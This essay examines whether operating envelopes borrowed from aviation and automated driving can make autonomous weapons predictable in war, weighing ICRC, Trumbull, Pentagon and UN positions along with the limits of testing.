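# Can operating limits make autonomous weapons predictable in war?

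## Operating envelopes, from automated driving to weapons

An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions in which engineers have designed a system to work and shown that it works acceptably. Aircraft makers have long used such envelopes, and developers of automated cars now base their safety arguments on them. A car that cannot cope with every road may still be safe on motorways in dry weather. Armed forces are applying the idea to weapons that select their own targets, hoping that a commander who cannot foresee each strike can still foresee roughly how the weapon will behave if it operates only in conditions where it has worked in testing. Critics reply that such conditions do not last in war, because opponents adapt, civilians move, and electronic attack disrupts the sensors a weapon might use to check its situation.

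### Flight envelopes and operational design domains

The flight envelope is the simplest case. At a minimum, it is a region on a chart of altitude against airspeed, with airspeed given as a Mach number (the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound). The aircraft type must work properly everywhere inside the region, and flying outside it is usually dangerous.

Even an operating envelope defined only by speed and altitude can contain mistakes. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine-learning component that operates only during takeoff. Its part of the flight envelope runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4, and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The engineers have too little takeoff data from below sea level to train a model, so they give the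 model a smaller region that starts at sea level. The speed limit is doubtful, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft or they missed a requirement. If they missed one, they find out only when cargo aircraft fly with the component.

In that case the envelope was too small, but an envelope that is too large is more dangerous. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for situations that lie inside an envelope on every parameter the engineers specified, but would lie outside it if the engineers had specified one more. An instrument that only checks altitude and speed against the chart gives no warning of such situations.

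In automated driving, the operating envelope is called the *operational design domain*. The usual definition, from the engineering body SAE International's standard J3016, is the operating conditions for which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard never defines "operating condition" and never relates the domain to the wider world. Shakeri therefore uses *operational domain* for everything vehicles may meet, including terrain, roads, weather and traffic, and operational design domain for the part of it in which a particular system can operate safely by design. Changing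 a car's sensors changes its operational design domain but not the operational domain.

Shakeri's example is a car that may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only up to 60 km/h. Each restriction becomes a statement about an attribute:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed ≤ 60 km/h

Each statement is true or false at a given time and place, and the car is within its operational design domain when all three are true. That domain is only part of the operational domain, which also includes country lanes and motorways where someone has climbed out of a broken-down van.

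Once a developer has defined the conditions in which a car will operate, the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* requires the developer to show that the car drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. A developer who cannot show that the car is safe enough may have to restrict the conditions further. Much of the method's appeal is that a system can still pass under these narrower conditions after failing a broader test.

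### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses a definition of this kind. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it among states, campaigners and scholars. A weapon can meet the definition without artificial intelligence, or even much electronics.

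The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes how these weapons select and strike targets in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure signals such as heat, shape, movement or radar. The weapon strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

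Several old weapons fit the definition. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions. A close-in weapon system, typically on a warship, detects incoming missiles and shoots them down at short range. A landmine explodes when a person or vehicle sets off its fuse. The ICRC counts it as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon, although the Pentagon exempts mines from its directive.

Apart from mines, armed forces mostly keep these weapons within narrow bounds already. According to the ICRC, the weapons are typically used against missiles, radars and warships, which are *military objectives by nature*, meaning that they are military in themselves and not only because of their present use or location. Most of the weapons operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC worries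 that these practices are loosening as militaries widen the range of targets and situations and develop weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area in search of a target.

Diplomats have settled on a somewhat narrower category, *lethal* autonomous weapons, which must also be capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. This characterization appears in the report of three years of sessions that a United Nations expert group adopted on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, specified that a system stays in the category even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. On that reading, an operating envelope is meant to make a weapon predictable and leaves it just as autonomous. But Human Rights Watch's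 *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text the states agreed on lost its references to predictability and reliability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it.

National rules are more explicit. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), borrows the term "operational design domain" from driving. Developers must test a system across the whole domain, including its boundaries, and show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside it. They must also plan for cases in which an adversary pushes the system outside the domain. The U.S. Department of Defense does not use the term but has much the same requirements. Its tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated against opponents who adapt. The weapon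 must also finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for input.

Other writers have applied the concept to neighbouring fields. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests a bounded "mission envelope" for software that helps to run military operations, a setting it calls uniquely adversarial. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt the operational design domain to automated cyber defence, and would authorise automated actions only if they are bounded, interruptible, recoverable and possible to reconstruct from evidence. A weapon can meet some of those conditions, but a strike is not recoverable once the warhead has detonated. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) claims that operational design domains have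 not been extended beyond the attributes of cars and roads, which understates the work on aircraft. Its further claim that most audits of AI systems ignore the conditions of use altogether is better founded.

### What makes a limit useful

An operating limit is informative to its user if people can state the relevant conditions, tests represent those conditions, the evidence stays current, and the system or its user can tell when the conditions no longer hold. In automated driving, all four are easier to achieve because roads are mapped, traffic follows rules, and a car in trouble can usually stop.

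Operating conditions are comparatively easy to state for roads, which are planned and classified, with lanes, signs, speed limits and rules that let road users know what to expect of each other. A developer who is unsure where to set a limit can choose a cautious one, since the drawback is that the car stops more often. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, call the operational design domain useful for this "relatively structured environment", and expect that machines in other places, such as people's homes, will face situations that vary in different ways. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that a complete description of a complex, open setting could be intractable, and this warning does not assume an enemy is present. Soldiers' maps do not show where the decoys are or which road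 refugees took that morning. Instead of traffic rules, soldiers have intelligence estimates and guesses about *countermeasures*, meaning anything an opponent does to make a weapon miss, fail or strike the wrong thing.

Tests must include operating conditions in the proportions in which they occur, because measured accuracy can depend on the mix. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical image classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who reverses the numbers measures 86 per cent. Both testers covered both animals, but neither result matches the classifier's true accuracy in Germany, which is 90.7 per cent because there are about three dogs to every four cats.

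A car developer can find out how often rain, darkness or cyclists occur on a given set of streets and weight the tests to match. Traffic rules keep that mix fairly steady, and the car can handle some untested situations by stopping. Even so, Leahy and colleagues point out that verifying a requirement such as fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways would mean operating an unverified system for a long time before the statistics were meaningful. In combat, the enemy can change the mix. An enemy who learned that the classifier was weak on dogs would send dogs, and the classifier's accuracy would drop to 85 per cent with no change in the software. Military testers therefore have to forecast what an intelligent enemy will choose to do, and such a forecast is less reliable than a traffic count.

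Test evidence can also become outdated. An environment is *non-stationary* when its statistical pattern changes, so that past data no longer describe it. Shakeri grants that the operational domain of automated driving can change over time and acquire new attributes. But road layouts and traffic codes change slowly, mostly with public notice, and for reasons unrelated to defeating automated cars. An operator can also take the cars off an altered street until someone has mapped and tested it again. In war, a weapon's success gives the other side a reason to change its vehicles, emissions and routes, and a commander under attack may be unable to withdraw the weapon while testers evaluate it under the new conditions. The U.S. Department of Defense addresses such changes by requiring new reviews. If the expected countermeasures or the intended environment differ so much that a modified weapon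 falls outside what senior officials approved, they must approve it again, once before development and once before fielding.

A machine also has to detect when it has left its operating envelope. A car can compare its position with a stored map, look for pedestrians with its cameras, and begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre when a condition fails. Leahy and colleagues add two complications that apply to any machine. A monitor may detect that the brakes have weakened without being able to determine whether to brake earlier, avoid hills or halt. The machine may also have a wrong model of its envelope, which is a different fault from being outside it and one that existing monitors are not built to detect.

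Opponents can make it harder for a weapon to detect that it has left its operating limits and to respond safely. They can *jam* a signal by drowning it in noise, or *spoof* it by replacing it with a false one, so that the weapon miscalculates its position. Some limits, such as a time limit, need no outside signal, but most depend on sensing the world. Stopping is also less safe for weapons than for cars. A car stopped at the kerb is usually safe, although pranksters have exploited this caution to strand robotaxis. A missile cannot stop in flight, and a defensive gun that ceases fire lets the incoming missile through. Asking an operator requires a radio link, which the enemy may have cut. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore tells its developers to consider whether a system that adversaries may push outside its operating domain should "fail safe", by falling back to a harmless state, or "fail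 operational", by continuing to work.

### The sceptical argument

A limit is *illusory* if it gives no good grounds for predicting how the weapon will behave, even when the weapon stays within it. Suppose a weapon may strike only inside a five-kilometre square. The limit is illusory if the weapon stays inside the square and still nobody has good grounds for saying what it will hit. If the unit ignores the rule and sends the weapon elsewhere, the unit is at fault, but that does not make the limit illusory.

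The argument that operating limits on autonomous weapons are illusory denies each of the four requirements:

1. Nobody can state in advance the combat conditions on which an autonomous weapon's behaviour depends.
2. Even if people could state them, tests could not represent them, because the opponent influences which conditions the weapon meets.
3. Even if tests represented them once, the evidence would not stay current, because opponents adapt sooner than testers can renew it.
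4. Even if the evidence were current, neither the weapon nor its user could reliably tell when the weapon had left the tested conditions, because opponents jam, spoof and deceive.

Therefore, operating limits on autonomous weapons in war are illusory.

Each of the four premises grants, for the sake of argument, what the previous one denies. A sceptic has a case if any one of them holds without exception. A defender has to answer all four, but only for some weapon and some mission.

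Premises 1 to 3 are objections to the claim that the weapon works within its limits. Premise 4 is an objection to relying on that claim on a given day, even if it is true. Suppose that tests justify 99 per cent confidence in a weapon within its limits, but jamming leaves its user only 60 per cent sure that it is within them. The tests then guarantee acceptable behaviour with a probability of 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59 per cent, and provide no assurance about the remaining cases.

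Scepticism here can mean either of two claims. The strong claim is that no limit can inform the user of an autonomous weapon in war, and one good counterexample would refute it. The weak claim is that limits are less informative in war than in driving, which could still be true however many such counterexamples there were. If "nobody can" is weakened to "people often cannot" in the premises, they support only the weak claim.

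The ICRC clearly accepts something like the weak claim. It holds that hacking, spoofing and deception make autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable" in armed conflict than in peacetime. Yet it also wants a treaty that restricts their targets, duration, area and situations of use, because it believes a commander can assess possible strikes in advance only under strict constraints. The strong claim, if true, would defeat the purpose of both that treaty and the Pentagon's directive, since both depend on limits being at least partly effective. The weak claim is compatible with both. It makes the dispute about how much predictability is enough, and the law of war supplies one standard for that.

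## How much predictability the law of war requires

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires the people who approve, choose and launch weapons to judge beforehand what an attack will do, but it sets no numerical threshold for how predictable a weapon must be. An operating limit is legally sufficient if it lets them make that judgement properly. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined that treaty, but the rules on distinction and proportionality still bind it as customary law, which develops from the general practice of states.

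### Duties before and during an attack

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets both conditions. A hill, a hotel where troops are staying, or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross may meet them only temporarily. When in doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

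The ICRC therefore thinks that general target profiles are much safer when they describe military objectives by nature than when they describe anything else. A weapon set to attack objects with an enemy submarine's sonar signature and shape is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one set to attack the kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over may well strike a truck carrying a fleeing family.

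*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both quantities are forecasts, so compliance depends on what the attacker could foresee rather than on the outcome. The harm includes foreseeable knock-on effects, such as a town losing its water after a strike damages a pumping station.

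When one activation may lead to several strikes, the commander also has to decide which advantages to weigh against which harms. The ICRC accepts that related strikes can contribute to a larger advantage. If loitering munitions hunt radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system, the commander may count each strike's contribution to disabling the whole system. If the strikes are not related in this way, the commander has to justify each possible strike separately.

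*Precautions in attack* are practical steps to protect civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones.

This duty limits how far a commander can rely on an operating envelope. An envelope amounts to a set of instructions issued before the attack, and the ICRC holds that such instructions are not enough on their own, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues while the attack is under way. It says a self-deactivation mechanism is not enough by itself either. If a weapon that someone can stop in time would achieve the attack's aim with less danger to civilians, the commander may have to use it instead of the autonomous one.

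A *weapons review* takes place much earlier. States that develop or acquire a new weapon must check whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Their reviewers consider the normal or expected circumstances of use. This is the legal duty closest to the engineers' idea of an operating envelope, because the state describes how it expects to use the weapon. A narrow description makes the weapon easier to approve, but it also makes it harder to justify using the weapon in circumstances the description leaves out. According to the ICRC, reviewers can do their work only if they can understand, predict and explain what the weapon does.

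Reviewers may not know which components make up the weapon they have to review. In EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari examines the definition that the United Nations expert group adopted in September 2026, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". In a networked force, one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a weather station whose data help a missile battery that could fire without them. Sari suggests that under the adopted wording, states may have to review such assets as parts of a weapon, and that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination counts as the weapon. Testers probably could not establish operating limits for a system without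 knowing which parts it includes.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

A weapon is *indiscriminate by nature* if, in the normal or expected circumstances of use, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Such a weapon is unlawful whoever uses it and should fail its weapons review. An *indiscriminate attack* is a particular use of a weapon, and the weapon itself may be lawful in other circumstances.

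The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that strikes a certain type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier. Activating it is an indiscriminate attack if the user can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or does not know what else in the area could trigger it. On this view, an attack made without knowing what the weapon might hit is unlawful even if no civilian vehicle turns up.

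The ICRC considers some autonomous weapons indiscriminate by nature. Its clearest example is a weapon that keeps learning after activation, because it may no longer behave in the way reviewers approved. The ICRC thinks machine-learning swarms with emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that is hard to foresee from the rules for each member, are likely to be indiscriminate by nature too. It reasons that commanders could know such a swarm's performance only as a probability distribution over the conditions they anticipate.

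That reason is too broad by itself, because artillery is lawful even though gunners also know where their shells will land only as a probability distribution. The difference would have to be that gunners know their distribution well and an opponent can do little to change it, whereas an opponent might be able to change a swarm's behaviour a great deal. Whether an opponent can do this depends on the swarm, and testers are better placed than lawyers to find out.

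The distinction between weapons and attacks also separates strong from weak scepticism about operating limits. If no limit could help the user of an autonomous weapon predict its behaviour in war, nobody could direct any such weapon as the law requires. All of them would then be indiscriminate by nature, including the guns that defend warships against missiles. The ICRC does not go that far. If limits are merely less informative in war than on the road, some autonomous weapons can be lawful, and the question for each attack is whether the commander knew enough at the time.

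### The ICRC's standard: all possible strikes

The ICRC sets out what the commander has to know in its position paper, published in October 2025 and since updated. Its argument depends on when an attack begins, and legal opinion is divided on this. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, rather than when an object triggers it, because after activation the weapon needs no human decision to select and strike a target. As a precedent, it cites the law on landmines, under which several of the rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

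The rest of the argument follows from that starting point:

1. People, not machines, must judge whether an attack is lawful.
2. With an autonomous weapon, they can make that judgement only before activation.
3. At that time they do not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.
4. They must therefore judge all possible strikes, throughout the area and the period in which the weapon is active, and ensure that every one would be lawful.
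5. In doing so, they must account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike.

A weapon that is active for a day over a town has more possible outcomes than any headquarters could examine, while one that is active for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea has few. The ICRC therefore insists on strict constraints to keep the number of possible outcomes small. By this argument, commanders could not carry out their legal duty without operating limits.

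Users must also understand how the weapon reacts to enemy interference. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs. An officer who does not know whether a bomb is guided by satellite or laser cannot tell whether spoofing or smoke might send it off course, and so cannot properly judge whether dropping it is lawful.

The same concern underlies the ICRC's judgement that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. It cites hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's. The ICRC does not compare autonomous weapons with artillery or tired soldiers, and it does not quantify the drop in reliability. Its judgement implies that a failure rate measured on a quiet test range is probably too low for combat, and that more tests on the same range would not show by how much.

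### Trumbull's standard: reasonable judgement

Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former U.S. State Department lawyer, takes a more permissive view in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). He accepts that these weapons make targeting less certain. A weapon may misidentify an object, for instance because the battlefield differs from its synthetic training data. Even if it identifies every object correctly, the commander may not know when or where it will strike.

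But Trumbull argues that the law has never required certainty. Commanders work with information that may be incomplete or wrong, and the law does not make them strictly liable for all harm to civilians. They must make a reasonable assessment in good faith, using the information they have or reasonably should have. He adds that long-range conventional weapons already involve this kind of uncertainty, since circumstances can change after launch.

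The comparison with long-range weapons supports only part of Trumbull's case. Someone who launches a missile at a barracks knows which building it should hit but is unsure who will be there. Someone who sends a loitering munition to find tanks is also unsure which vehicle it will strike, and in which street. The comparison shows that uncertainty does not in itself make a weapon unlawful, but not that commanders may reasonably accept the additional uncertainty. Trumbull does not claim that they always may. He thinks it depends on the weapon's capabilities, how the operator uses it and the surroundings.

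Neither side in this dispute demands certainty. The ICRC counts only reasonably foreseeable changes, and its proposed treaty rule would require users to be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. Both sides insist that humans cannot delegate the legal judgement to a machine, and think limits on time and place can make that judgement easier.

The ICRC and Trumbull disagree mainly about the risk that remains once the limits are in place. The ICRC wants every possible strike to be lawful, so a single foreseeable unlawful strike is a reason to tighten the limits or leave the weapon switched off. Trumbull would let commanders reduce the risk and then accept what remains if it is reasonable. In his example, a munition sometimes mistakes school buses for armoured vehicles, and he suggests using it at night, when the buses are probably empty. This addresses the danger to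 children, but an empty bus is still a civilian object, and a commander who can reasonably expect one to trigger the weapon has not met the ICRC's standard.

They also disagree about fixed rules. The treaty the ICRC wants would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Trumbull would have developers build in adjustable settings and let trained operators choose among them. An operator might still use the weapon in a city, but with a smaller warhead. Part of this difference is between existing law and the law the ICRC wants. The ICRC grants that existing law does not answer every question and that states disagree about which limits follow from it. A commander who activated an autonomous weapon near a few farmhouses would violate the proposed treaty but might not violate any existing rule.

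Even Trumbull's more lenient standard requires a commander's judgement to be reasonable, which means it must have grounds, and an illusory limit provides none. Suppose a weapon passed its tests in open desert, and a commander sends it into a wooded valley where the enemy has begun to use decoys. Good faith is no defence if the commander should have known that the tests did not apply there. If the sceptical argument is sound, it therefore counts against relying on operating limits under Trumbull's standard as well as the ICRC's. Trumbull's standard lets commanders act on less information than the ICRC's does, but the limits must still provide some.

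### The Pentagon's performance tests

The U.S. Department of Defense has translated the general idea of a dependable weapon into requirements that testers can use, though none are numerical. The January 2023 edition of its directive, which replaced one from 2012, requires a weapon to keep its engagements within the commander's intended time and area. It also sets two general tests. The weapon must function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and it must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

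The requirement about adversaries is the hardest to test, because testers have to decide which countermeasures are realistic before the enemy has tried them. They don't have to consider every conceivable trick, much as the ICRC doesn't expect commanders to consider changes that nobody could reasonably foresee. The directive's definition of failure has no such limit and includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, as well as coding errors and human mistakes. A developer therefore cannot blame a wrongful strike on enemy countermeasures and say that the weapon did not fail.

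The U.S. Department of Defense defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and notes that it does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. An unintended engagement is a strike on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, and the term includes unacceptable collateral damage. The standard of testing has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a small interceptor over open sea could presumably pass on evidence that would be inadequate for a large warhead near a town.

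The department tolerates some unintended strikes, which puts it closer to Trumbull than to the ICRC. But passing the tests does not make a weapon lawful. The directive requires a separate legal review, and commanders must still follow the law of war each time they use the weapon. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Certain supervised defensive weapons are exempt from that approval, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need, but the testing requirement still applies in both cases.

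### The United Nations talks

Diplomats have spent years trying to agree on an international standard under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates particular weapons. The expert group's draft of December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), contains two relevant prohibitions. The first would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully. The second would prohibit the use of any lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

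The ban on unforeseeable effects comes close to defining an adequate operating limit in law. Commanders would have to foresee what the attack would do and be able to contain it, but they would not need to foresee each step the software takes. Because the ban depends on the circumstances of use, the same weapon could be acceptable at sea but not in a suburb.

By July 2026 the draft also contained a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) singled out the ban on unforeseeable effects and also mentioned this paragraph. The adopted report mentions none of these four qualities. According to Human Rights Watch, it also omits the draft's references to design and development, but it still affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

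Something like the ban on unforeseeable effects seems to have survived too. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing session, Türkiye's delegate referred to obligations worded with "must" in several paragraphs, including paragraph 32, which contained the ban in the July draft. The delegate also insisted that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations. A week later, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. He said that the report's measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

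Dropping the word "predictability" may change little for commanders, because nobody can anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. It matters more for designers, because a duty to build predictable weapons would have applied years before any attack, when the design is still cheap to change. A ban on certain uses applies only when someone is about to use the weapon.

The September text had the support of 128 states, The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Fewer states supported binding rules. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiating them, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. But decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single state can block them. Russia told the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that existing humanitarian law fully applies and that it saw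 no convincing argument for additional restrictions.

The Review Conference in November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week but shrank in successive drafts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m.

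The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding. In the meantime, each state applies its own reading of the existing rules. An army that accepts Trumbull's reading could therefore consider it lawful to activate a weapon that the ICRC would want left off.

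## Whether combat conditions can be specified in advance

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that nobody can specify in advance the combat conditions on which an autonomous weapon's behaviour depends. Engineers specify such conditions for automated driving, and their method helps identify what makes the task difficult in war.

### How engineers describe a driving domain

In Shakeri's scheme for automated cars, each attribute has a set of possible values. Road type, for instance, may be motorway, regional or rural, and a pedestrian is either present or absent. The operational domain is the product of these sets, meaning every way of choosing one value for each attribute:

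operational domain = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Here D₁ is the set of values for the first attribute, D₂ the set for the second, and so on. Three road types and two pedestrian values give six combinations. If a car may drive only on motorways without pedestrians, its operational design domain contains one of those six.

Each new attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and an eleventh raises the total to more than four million. At one test a minute, a tester would need about two years without a break to test the first million. Speed and temperature add even more combinations because they vary continuously and have infinitely many values until engineers divide them into bands.

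Wiesbrock, whose main example is automatic trains, proposes dividing conditions into classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any example within a class. If an image classifier fails more often on striped cats than on black ones, the class "cat" is too broad. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly apply this rule systematically with realistic resources, but argues that even a rough model of the conditions is better than none.

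Testers do not have to try all million combinations. Some never occur, such as skiers in a hot, dry region, an example Wiesbrock gives. If each failure depends on at most two conditions, such as rain combined with darkness, testers need only cover every pair of values. Ten attributes with four values each have 720 such pairs, and one test run covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all. The number of combinations is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seems, provided engineers know which attributes to list and what values they can take.

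### Combat attributes that resist listing

Weather, terrain and time of day are as easy to specify in advance for a weapon as for a self-driving car, but enemy intent, deception, damage and interactions with other weapons are much harder to specify.

No sensor measures intent, even though engineers can write down "the enemy intends to attack" as a condition that is either true or false. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and attack. A machine that registers only shapes and movements may not be able to tell them apart, yet the law protects only the first.

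An enemy can deceive a weapon in an open-ended number of ways. Engineers could specify only whether a decoy is present, but that would put a plywood tank in the same class as an inflatable one with a heater inside. The two will probably deceive a weapon at different rates, so the class is too coarse by Wiesbrock's rule. Testers can divide it further only by the decoy designs they know about, and the enemy may be building a new one.

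Damage changes both the target and the weapon. A burning tank may still match its infrared profile after the crew has fled, and a tank that has lost its turret may no longer match any target profile. A nearby explosion may slightly misalign one of the weapon's sensors without disabling it.

A munition's interactions depend on the equipment that other forces bring to the battle. An army can test the munition alongside its own jammers, and perhaps its allies', but not alongside enemy equipment it has neither captured nor heard of.

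Davidovic and Regan write in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that testers of weapons that use machine learning would have to cover an "immense, if not infinite" range of scenarios. They grant that testers can try conventional weapons in only a fraction of possible settings too. They add that each new environment may require new tests, but that it is hard to say what makes an environment new. A weapon that works in one valley may or may not need retesting for the next, where the villages have metal roofs.

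Even so, Davidovic and Regan recommend that armies introduce such weapons gradually, within "clearly defined operational envelopes". This advice makes sense only if someone can define those envelopes, so their account fits weak scepticism about limits better than strong scepticism.

### A review of 240 military testing practices

The most systematic recent evidence is *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a review that Ulysse Richard, Heather Frase and colleagues published in August 2026. It covers AI agents, software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. In the review's scenarios, the agents help commanders plan operations, allocate units and track a battle.

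The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if a document described it in enough detail to identify what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They then identified the assumptions behind each practice about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen specialists, whom they found through personal contacts.

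The review lists eight assumptions and argues that AI agents weaken all of them. One is that testers can sort a system's behaviour into classes and let one example stand for each class. The review shows how this can go wrong, using the example of software that proposes reassigning military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit screening the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "unit reassignment" and may then test only the harmless one.

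Richard and colleagues conclude that the command-and-control setting, unlike a driving domain, "is contested and resists comparable specification". This is a judgement, and they did not measure how completely either setting can be specified. They say they ran no tests and inferred most of the strain on existing methods from how agents work. They also relied on public documents, so classified programmes may have dealt with some of the problems.

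The researchers conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how an agent will behave in the field, but that testers could support narrower claims if the necessary methods mature. With a bounded mission envelope, for example, testers would claim only that an agent is dependable in one role under stated assumptions, and would sample only from those conditions. To limit the number of tests, they would assume that failures depend on only a few conditions at a time, but the researchers caution that nobody has validated this assumption for AI agents.

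Another narrower claim concerns rules that a separate checker enforces before the agent acts, such as a requirement for prior authorisation of certain actions. The checker can block a forbidden action even if nobody has listed everything the agent might attempt.

It is uncertain how far this applies to weapons. The review does not cover munitions, and it leaves out rule-based software and older forms of machine learning, which probably control most autonomous weapons now in service. Such weapons are in one respect easier to specify than agents, because a defensive gun can do little except aim, fire and hold fire. But the gun operates in the same contested surroundings, so the doubts raised in the review about specifying those surroundings also apply to it.

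### Whether war supplies enough data

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine learning has made prediction cheaper, but that its usefulness still depends on good data and clear judgements about what matters, and that war may lack both. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of inferring missing information from available information, as when software infers from a heat pattern that an object is a tank. In one of their examples, summarised by Georgia Tech, where Lindsay worked, the mining company Rio Tinto runs self-driving trucks with abundant, predictable data on routes and traffic. People need to step in only for something like a closed road, whereas armies seldom have data of that quality about an enemy.

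In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether people can define clearly what they want done. They expect machines to take over much of logistics, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, and people to keep strategy, where neither is true. The risky combination is a clear goal with sparse data, because nothing in the instructions prevents a machine from acting on a bad inference. Their example is an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops after a false match. They add that a savvy adversary will try to change any problem that AI becomes good at solving.

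*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes a similar case about autonomous military systems. It argues that they cannot always be expected to perform in use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate. When UNIDIR launched the report, it said that the harsh, changing and adversarial nature of conflict makes it hard to collect the right data. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about strategic warning, where analysts often lack adequate information, partly because of spoofing and corrupted data.

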